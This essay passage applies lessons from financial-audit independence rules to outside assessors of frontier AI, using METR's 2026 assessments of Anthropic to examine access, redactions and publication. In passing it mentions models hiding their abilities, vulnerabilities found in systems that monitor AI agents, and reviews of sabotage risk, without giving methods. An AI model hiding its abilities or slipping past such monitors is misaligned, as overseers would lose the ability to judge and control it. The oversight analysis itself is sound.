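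She could still assess other developers, but her shares could affect those assessments too. There are so few frontier companies that a harsh report on one may help its rivals, which would give her a reason to be too strict if she owns shares in a rival. Rule 2-01 does not specifically ban shares in a client's competitors. An AI rule probably needs to ban them for lead assessors, or at least require the whole team to disclose their holdings in every frontier developer.

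Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Given what happened at PwC, it would be unwise to rely on assessors alone to fill them in. Private shares are in one respect easier to check than listed ones, because the developer keeps its own list of who holds its shares and options. To enforce the register, an accreditation body could compare that list with the names on the assessment team before work begins, and bar a lead assessor with a conflict of interest from starting.

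An assessing organisation that relies on a developer for much of its income has a financial stake in that developer. Brundage and colleagues say audit firms should avoid material dependence on any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An assessor that works only for frontier developers, and earns the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to keep each at 10%. One that charges a developer $2 million a year would need total yearly fees of about $13 million to meet the 15% limit and $20 million to meet the 10% limit. Few specialist assessors are that large, and Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold.

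An assessor could also stay under the limit by working for AI companies that aren't at the frontier or by earning money from work other than audits. Non-audit income is safe only if it doesn't come from the companies being assessed, as accountants learned through damaging experience.

### Consulting for an audit client

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron reported to shareholders that in 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was relying on checks that its own staff had carried out. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and they chose to do so after noting that fees from Enron might reach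 $100 million a year.

Consulting was probably not the whole explanation. Without it, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose.

A PwC case from the same period shows more plainly how an auditor can end up judging its own work. The SEC found that the firm had broken the independence rules in 16 audits of 16 public companies. One was Pinnacle Holdings, which had bought assets from Motorola in 1999. PwC helped Pinnacle set up $24 million in improper reserves, according to GlobeSt's *SEC Fines Pricewaterhouse Coopers $5M in Pinnacle and Avon Violations* (2002). Pinnacle then wrongly recorded $8.5 million of costs as assets instead of deducting them from its profit. These costs included $6.8 million in fees to PwC for consulting and other non-audit work. PwC was therefore auditing how Pinnacle accounted for PwC's own fees.

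The SEC tried to separate auditing from consulting in 2000. A Cato Institute article complained that the SEC had not given the profession's own reforms a chance to work. In CFO magazine, a finance director who had been an audit manager at KPMG and Andersen found it hard to imagine his old staff giving in to a consulting client, though he accepted that appearances mattered. The rules the SEC adopted that year still allowed much consulting.

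After Enron, Congress tightened the rules for auditors with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The auditor of a listed company may not keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do actuarial work for it or run its internal audit. The auditor also may not manage the company, recruit its executives, act as its investment bank or lawyer, or serve as its expert witness. The SEC's Rule 2-01 defines each of these services. For the first five, the test is whether the auditor would later have to audit the results. Other services, such as most tax advice, are legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The rule also bars audit partners from earning bonuses for selling other services to their audit clients.

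The European Union has its own list of banned non-audit services and caps fees for the rest. Under Regulation 537/2014, those fees may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. At Enron's audit fee of $25 million a year, the cap would have limited Andersen to $17.5 million of other work. A cap makes a client less valuable to the auditor, but it doesn't prevent self-review. A consultant who designs a company's whole control system should not audit it, even if the fee for the design was small.

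### Whether consulting fees lower audit quality

Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting does. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying relatively more for non-audit services showed more signs of manipulated profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) used a different measure of manipulation, and most of the relationship disappeared. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that, among companies in financial distress, auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail.

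Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts. They found no consistent link between these corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for designing financial systems or running internal audits, two services Congress had by then banned auditors from providing to companies they audit. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had to correct their accounts less often.

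None of these studies assigned consulting contracts at random, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't. The results could also be weak even if consulting does compromise auditors, because an auditor who advises a client learns more about it and so may discover more flaws while reporting a smaller share of them. If consulting raised the chance of discovering a flaw from 60% to 70% and lowered the chance of reporting a discovered flaw from 80% to 69%, the public would learn of about 48% of flaws with or without the consulting. A study of finished accounts would find no effect, although the auditor had become less independent.

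The research therefore gives stronger support for banning assessors from auditing their own work than for banning all consulting. The objection to self-review applies whatever the fee, and the Pinnacle case shows how self-review can go wrong.

### Auditing safeguards that the assessor helped to design

Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and other services such as consulting, but AI assessors often do work that falls between the two. They test a model, tell the developer what went wrong, and test it again after the developer makes changes. A good way to separate acceptable help from self-review is to apply the SEC's test of whether the assessor would later have to judge the results of its own work.

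- An evaluator reports that a filter misses questions in certain languages, the developer fixes the filter, and the evaluator tests it again. This is normal assessment, because the evaluator found the fault but did not design the repair.
- An evaluator proposes a new design for the filter and helps to build it. It should not audit that filter, since it would have to admit that its own design was poor.
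- A consultancy writes the tests that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The consultancy may run those tests well, but somebody else should judge whether they measure the right thing.
- A research group publishes a test for anyone to use, and a developer adopts it. The group has no client to please, but it has a reputation to protect, so another assessor should again judge whether the test is suitable.

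The middle two cases would disqualify an assessor only from part of an audit. A consultancy that designed a developer's tests for biological risk could still examine the developer's protection against theft, as long as it did not depend on the developer's fees and no part of the second task relied on the first. But another team at the consultancy could not take over the biological part, because it would share its colleagues' interest in a good result. Rule 2-01 treats an accounting firm and all its divisions and associated entities as one auditor for the same reason.

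The length of the bar is harder to decide. A developer may reuse a safeguard across models for years, so a two-year bar could expire while the assessor's design was still in use. It would make more sense to bar the assessor while a substantial part of its work remains in the system, and perhaps for a year afterwards. The developer would have to record who designed what, and the assessor would need to see that record before accepting the job.

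### Rotation of partners and firms

Andersen had audited Enron for 16 years, long enough for the two companies' staff to know each other well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews the lead's work to step down after five years in a row. Rule 2-01 then bars both from those roles at that client for five years. Other senior partners on the audit can stay for seven years and must then leave for two.

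In the United States, the accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely. Congress asked the General Accounting Office, its research and audit agency, to study whether firms should rotate too. The agency concluded in 2003 that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). Since 2016, the European Union has required banks, insurers and companies whose shares or bonds trade on a regulated market to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly.

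Rotating firms has the clear advantage of reducing the future profit in the silence inequality. For the client worth $2 million a year, the balance point falls from about 17% with five years of profit ahead to about 3% in the final year before compulsory rotation. Changing the lead partner does not reduce the firm's future profit, though it may well change how the partner behaves.

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) examines the effect of rotation using Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Researchers can normally see only the final accounts. According to ACCA (2018), auditors made adjustments in 77% of cases when the partner was in the final year before compulsory rotation, 75% when a new partner was in the first year, and 66% in years that rotation did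 not affect. Adjustments that lowered profits were nearly twice as common as those that raised them, and cut reported profits by 16.2% on average.

The increase in the final year suggests that rotation works partly as a form of peer review. The departing partner knew the client as well as ever, but also knew that a successor would soon look through the same accounts. One of the researchers links the results to the importance of personal relationships in Chinese business, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

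American evidence is less favourable. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found lower-quality accounts in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one, especially at larger clients. For partners outside the four biggest firms, the difficulties lasted at least three years. Both studies may be right, since they measure different things. A new partner may be quicker to challenge the errors she sees but miss others because she does not yet know where to look.

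In China, audit partners who rotate off a client can return after two years, which may be too short a break to end a close relationship. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had received larger adjustments just before the two years ended, and that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Clients who disliked a stricter replacement seem to have waited for the old partner to come back.

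### Inspectors who return to the same factory

Familiarity also affects people who inspect working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed more than 10,000 inspections that one auditing firm made of factories supplying multinational companies. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when one of their members had inspected the factory before, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

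Factories may improve after an inspection, which would also lower the count. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each factory with itself and accounting for how many times inspectors had already visited. The firm also told them that it assigned inspectors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead, so it was not deliberately sending lenient inspectors back to good factories.

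Familiarity with a particular factory made inspectors slightly more lenient. Who paid mattered about twice as much, as inspections recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. The study also found that teams with a more experienced member recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. Each additional training course was associated with another 0.14 violations. For AI, these findings favour moving experienced assessors between developers over replacing them with newcomers.

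The rotation period would also need rethinking. A financial auditor signs one report a year for each client, but an AI assessor that tests four models a year from the same developer would complete 20 assessments in five years, negotiating access and wording each time. Three years might be a better limit for such a lead assessor, though no study has tested that number.

### Job moves between assessor and developer

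Enron hired many people from its auditor, Andersen, including Richard Causey, who became Enron's chief accounting officer. An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it, and once hired, knows how to steer former colleagues away from a problem.

Rule 2-01 requires members of the audit team to wait at least one year before taking a senior post with influence over the client's financial reports, such as finance director, chief executive or board member. The wait can be longer than a year, because the team member must have been off the audit for a full year before audit work began on the current year's accounts. If the client hires someone too early, its audit firm is no longer independent and the client needs another one. This gives the client a strong reason to obey the rule, even though the audit firm can't control whom the client hires.

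A one-year gap cannot prevent an auditor from being lenient while waiting for a job offer, so the SEC expects the largest audit firms to require staff to report job negotiations with a client, to take those staff off the audit immediately and to review the work they have already done on it.

People who move the other way, from the client to the audit firm, face no fixed waiting period, but they may not take part in, or influence, the audit of any period in which the client employed them. Someone who left a company in June 2025 could not work on the audit of its 2025 accounts but could, under this rule alone, work on the audit of its 2026 accounts.

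That rule would be too weak for AI, because a developer may still be selling a model, or using a safeguard, that the former employee helped to build years earlier. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Someone coming from a developer should probably wait until the systems she worked on are no longer part of the assessment, and for at least a year or two so that personal loyalties can weaken. For someone going to a developer, the SEC's list of senior posts would also need to change, because the people with the most influence over an AI assessment write the developer's safety reports, run its internal tests and negotiate access, and many of them are not executives.

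### The shortage of qualified people

All these restrictions shrink an already small pool of experts. A strict rule might replace people who know a developer's systems with accountants and lawyers who have no ties to the developer but don't know where its safeguards are likely to fail. Rotation then removes assessors just as they have learned how a company works. In DeAngelo's terms, independence rules could lower the chance of discovering a flaw by more than they raise the chance of reporting it.

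If an assessor with ties has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw and a 60% chance of reporting it once found, the public learns of the flaw 48% of the time. A replacement who reports 95% of what he finds is an improvement only if he has at least a 51% chance of finding the flaw. He may meet that threshold when assessing well-documented safeguards. An outsider could easily fall short on a specialised question, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the objection to disqualifying the assessor with ties is then strong.

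Much of the loss is avoidable if the bars apply to individuals instead of whole organisations. If four assessing firms of 20 people each had one employee who used to work for the developer, a bar on firms would exclude all 80 people, while a bar on individuals would exclude four. The SEC's category of covered persons follows this principle for shareholdings, though it sensibly includes the bosses of the people on the audit. Individual bars do not help when the whole organisation has the interest, for example because the developer provides much of its income or uses a safeguard the organisation designed.

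Mixed teams, in which a developer's recent employees do only a narrow technical task, can preserve some of the remaining knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the team's lead sign the findings, to discourage the lead from acting as a front for those employees, and they cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. The task should be one another person can repeat, such as running a fixed set of attacks or explaining how a monitoring system stores its records. People without ties to the developer should decide whether the results show that a model is safe, because that judgment leaves much more room for bias.

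A mixed team can also reduce the knowledge lost through rotation. If the lead rotates off one year and the senior engineers the next, someone on the team always knows the developer's systems. The outgoing lead could spend a few weeks answering the new lead's questions without taking part in any conclusions.

Phasing in the rules would give the pool of assessors time to grow. When the SEC tightened its rules for auditors in 2003, it gave them a year to finish existing contracts for newly banned services, and it started compulsory rotation later for the partners who reviewed an audit than for those who led it. AI would need a longer phase-in, because training a specialist takes more time than ending a consulting contract. Temporary exceptions could become permanent as developers and assessors get used to them, but an expiry date written into the rule would make them harder to extend quietly.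 Brundage and colleagues would also require assessors to justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

Rule 2-01 exempts an accounting firm with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed audit clients from rotating its partners, as long as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees auditors, reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. This lets a small firm keep its only expert in place, subject to outside review. A similar exemption would suit AI well, since most assessors are small, but it would need an inspector with enough expertise to review their work.

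Regulators should expect to revise whatever rules they choose. The SEC is reviewing its own rules after more than two decades, and its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said that some provisions may be antiquated, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. He has denied that the aim is to relax them (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). In May 2026 he also urged the oversight board to reconsider its separate ethics rules, which it had adopted as a temporary measure more than 20 years earlier and which now conflict with newer requirements (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026).

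## Who controls access to evidence and the right to publish

Even an assessor with no financial or staffing ties to a developer depends on it for evidence, because the developer controls the computers that run the model and hold the training records and internal test results. Financial auditors have a legal right to evidence. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 entitles a company's auditor to see its books at any time and makes it a crime for the company's officers to knowingly mislead the auditor. AI assessors mostly have only the access their contract gives them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

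This control adds two steps to DeAngelo's account of audit quality. The flaw has to be visible in the evidence that the developer supplies, and the finding has to survive the developer's edits:

P(public learns of the flaw) = P(evidence shows it) × P(assessor notices it) × P(assessor reports it) × P(finding survives editing)

If an assessor notices 80% of serious flaws, reports 90% of those, sees all the evidence and publishes freely, the public learns of 72% of the flaws. If the developer supplies evidence in which only 70% of the flaws are visible and edits out one finding in five, the figure falls to 40%. Bans on fees and shareholdings address only the assessor's honesty. Even if it reported everything it noticed, the figure would rise only to 45%, because the assessor would still miss some flaws and the developer would still limit the evidence and remove findings.

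### Where a developer can narrow an assessment

A developer's first opportunity to influence an audit is the contract, which sets the risks the work covers. A developer worried about its cybersecurity can commission a study of biological risk instead. The contract also determines whether the developer may refuse later requests and whether it may pull out without anyone announcing it.

The developer then supplies a model, which may be an early version, because training often continues until shortly before release, or may lack the filters that customers will encounter. The developer also decides how long the assessor has, how much computing power it may use and whether it can read the reasoning the model writes before answering. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it could read the model's reasoning for ten business days.

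Short tests of a very capable model may be inconclusive, and as models outgrow the available tests, assessors come to rely more on what developers tell them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Doing so by testing alone would have required developing more hard tasks. METR judged that the model was roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that view. For the later Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and trends and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

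Whoever chooses the documents and interviewees can shape the conclusion, even unintentionally, and summaries are a particular problem. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative, and METR thought the sample was too small to show much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

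METR wrote the first draft of its Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. The summary appeared in Anthropic's own system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A company should be able to correct factual errors, but a right to edit also lets it ask for milder wording. For the February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix showing readers what had changed.

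The developer may also have a right to remove confidential material before publication, and it decides whether to invite the assessor back. Most of these decisions don't require bad faith. For example, a developer may offer ten days of access only because the release is three weeks away.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. The access they propose includes a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, and should increase with the audit's scope and level of assurance.

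- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can draw conclusions about risks across the company, including from models it uses only internally.
- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still less for granted while examining the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks.
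- AAL-4 requires enough access to rule out the possibility that the company has deceived the auditor about anything that matters.

AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

If a developer claims to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, an AAL-1 auditor could check the figure against documents the developer supplies. An AAL-2 auditor might examine the records of individual computing jobs and question the people who schedule them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the records cover every machine the company uses, including any in undisclosed data centres. The phrase "independently audited" could describe all three checks. After its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the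 risk of sabotage by AI models, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows that an assessor with generous access can learn a lot, but that little of it may reach the public. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models help build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can check them.

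METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations and included scores for unreleased models. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

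Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure close to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

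METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

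#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms allowed METR to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

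Anthropic also narrowed the work midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed this. It also disclosed that one of its team members had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

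#### The review of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, having seen a private version of the report. In the published version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

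*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for reaching a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

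Readers of the August report had no way to know how close the private estimate was until 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the review refers to. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its old rate, it made more progress in those weeks than it would previously have made in seven months.

#### What a reader can infer

The public can reasonably conclude that an unpaid outside team with unusual access thinks a doubling is likely. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, went further. She concluded from the public version and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week that it might soon cross it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had done so, a judgment it based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations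 for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Other inferences are much weaker. Without the redacted evidence, readers cannot check the 80% estimate or weigh explanations other than AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and regrets Anthropic's redactions on this point. Anyone forecasting the next year would want those details most. The assessment also gives no information about how Anthropic divides its computing power. The dropped check is neither evidence that the company had something to hide nor grounds for reassurance.

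METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would most want a second opinion on this kind of evidence, because the auditors studied by Moore and colleagues were swayed by their role when judging ambiguous cases. METR had no fee at stake, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that it softened its findings. It publicly contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's own report and complained prominently about the redactions. But readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

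### Testing models and checking promises

The Frontier Model Forum and academic researchers describe outside assessments that require different kinds of access. The Forum's confirmatory assessments check a developer's own tests and require the test records. Its robustness assessments require a model and enough time to test it. A developer can provide all of this without showing how its managers decide what to release.

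In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews that assess whether a company is following its own safety framework, the policy in which it says what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The reviewer therefore needs evidence of what the company has done, such as internal records and interviews. The paper addresses six design questions: who conducts the review, which sources they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose publicly, how the findings affect later decisions, and when reviews take place. For each, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

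A compliance review can catch a company that tests its models well and then ignores the results. But it judges the company against its own framework, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. A robustness assessment avoids this problem because outsiders use their own methods and may find a danger that the framework omits. In 2026, METR combined the two approaches. It checked Anthropic's reasoning, made its own estimate from the company's data and compared the result with a threshold in the company's policy. That comparison produced the most awkward finding for Anthropic, and METR could not have made it without seeing the private report.

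### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what assessors see and publish. One is the risk of theft, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target, and assessors are usually smaller and less well defended. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

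Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how an evaluator got past the filters on biological weapons would help someone trying to do the same.

Trade secrets are a harder case, because a developer can label almost anything commercially sensitive. Anthropic's argument is stronger than the usual one, because publishing details of its research methods could help rivals move faster and so increase the risk that METR was assessing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made a similar case and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This reasoning applies well to a description of a new training method. It is less convincing for a rough estimate of how much faster the company is progressing, although rivals could infer even from that estimate that a faster method exists.

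On-site review addresses much of the concern about theft because the assessor works on the developer's premises and equipment, and the evidence never leaves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team had six members, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. However, the November assessment showed that a developer may still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion it cannot block.

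Shorter visits can work too. METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and a METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An access agreement should therefore last long enough for the assessor to check the fixes.

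On-site review also makes the familiarity threat worse, because auditors who work in a developer's offices for months may grow fond of its staff. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that the developer cannot share directly. The summaries would need careful checking if the developer's own model wrote them.

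### Protecting access and publication

The simplest protection is to settle access before the work starts. A contract, or a law such as the one in Illinois, could specify the model version, the categories of records, the minimum time and the assessor's right to choose whom it interviews. Lawyers may then offer only what the contract requires. METR's experience suggests that a cooperative developer will sometimes provide more than expected, so the agreed list should be a minimum, with room to follow up on unexpected findings.

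The assessor should also have a duty to report every refusal and every limit on its scope. Under international auditing standards, a financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence on an important matter must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. METR had permission to disclose redactions, but another assessor might negotiate worse terms or choose to stay quiet. The duty would become a structural rule if the body that registers certificates rejected any report without a list of refused requests. A developer could still refuse a request, but readers of the report would know about it.

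A company's redactions need to be judged by someone outside the company. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance. In its review of a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions against four criteria: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text was material to any of METR's disagreements with the company. Not all omissions get this kind of review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

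The same criteria would suit redactions to an assessor's report, but the assessor should not apply them, since it wants to be invited back. A third party with access to the full text could decide within a fixed period, and could ask for a range or a rounded figure where an exact number would reveal too much. Commercial secrets in AI lose their value quickly, so a redaction made to protect a lead over rivals could expire after a year unless the developer showed it was still needed. Instructions for causing harm could stay hidden indefinitely.

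Experts disagree about how much evidence the public needs. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and want auditors to examine them and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, because the science of judging whether humans might lose control of AI is too immature for anyone to rely on a conclusion alone. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell a tough assessor from a friendly one. Readers can interpret a financial auditor's short opinion because they know roughly which standards the auditor applied. No comparable standards exist for estimating how fast AI is accelerating research, so Cotra's argument is stronger for now, at least where the evidence would not help attackers or speed up rivals.

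A regulator could see material that is withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full, unredacted report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. It would be safer for the assessor to send the regulator's copy directly, so that the developer could not edit it. The regulator would then need security good enough to protect the secrets and staff able to understand them.

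Outsiders can also test the public version of a model without special access. They may fear that the developer will close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use, which can prohibit attacks that safety testers have to try. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith research and auditing, but only for people who follow established good practice. These testers would see much less than METR saw at Anthropic, but they would not risk losing an invitation by publishing their findings.

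## Reporting lines, pay and system permissions inside the assessing organisation

An assessor who has good access to a developer and owns no shares in it can still face pressure from her own colleagues. Somebody at the assessing organisation negotiated the contract and wants the developer to renew it. If that person sets her bonus or can edit her report, she has a personal reason to keep the developer happy.

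### Sales, pay and promotion

Pay can give an employee more reason to stay silent about a flaw than her employer has. Suppose a developer pays an assessing organisation $4 million a year, and the lead assessor receives 2.5% of those fees, or $100,000, as a bonus. If her silence would keep the developer as a client for five more years, she would earn $500,000 in bonuses. If exposure would cost her the job and $1 million in future earnings, she gains on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. The organisation in the earlier example, which stood to gain $10 million from silence and lose $60 million if exposed, should want her to speak up whenever that chance is above 17%. When it is between 17% and 50%, the bonus rewards her for hiding a flaw her employer would want to know about.

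Removing the commission solves that problem, but the organisation still has to decide whom to reward and promote. In *Operational Separation* (2024), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), tells the four largest accounting firms to reward audit partners mainly for high-quality work and to cut their pay when the work is poor. Partners should earn nothing for passing sales to the rest of the firm. The firms should also consider how difficult and risky each audit was, since partners would otherwise do best by avoiding hard clients.

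An AI assessor could judge quality from back-checks, outside inspections and the errors that reviewers find. Client satisfaction scores would bring back the commercial pressure, and a bonus for each flaw reported would encourage assessors to exaggerate.

Separating sales from assessment means that one group negotiates the fee and another reaches the conclusion. The assessors estimate how much time and access they need before anyone quotes a price, and sales staff do not see draft findings. An organisation of 20 people may have no sales department, and its founder may both sign the contracts and supervise the work. In that case the founder should at least be unable to change a conclusion, and an outside board member could set the assessors' pay.

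### Outside committees and quality systems

Certification bodies, which certify that companies' management systems meet a standard, have long used committees of outsiders to watch for commercial pressure. The 2011 edition of their international standard, ISO/IEC 17021, required such a committee and let it go to outside authorities if managers ignored its advice. The looser 2015 edition, ISO/IEC 17021-1, requires a certification body to consult a balanced range of interested parties about threats to its impartiality, and mentions a committee as one way to do so. A committee that can alert the accreditation body, which can suspend the certifier, is much closer to a structural rule than one that can only advise managers and depends on their willingness to listen.

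Accounting firms also need a firm-wide quality system under the international standard ISQM 1. The firm sets quality objectives, identifies and responds to risks to meeting them, and evaluates the whole system every year. The standard's eight components include ethics, client acceptance, staffing and monitoring. ISQM 1 makes the chief executive or managing partner ultimately responsible for the system and requires the firm to put someone in charge of compliance with independence rules, so it is clear who is accountable for a breach. However, a managing partner is usually also responsible for the firm's revenue, which can conflict with the duty to protect independence.

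The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* found that most of the largest British firms were strengthening their systems, but that this was not always producing consistently good individual audits.

The American counterpart, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which wrote QC 1000, says older interim standards apply until then. In September 2026 the board adopted amendments, subject to SEC approval, that would let firms divide certain quality roles among several people or give them to outsiders (PCAOB, 2026). This could weaken the idea of one responsible person.

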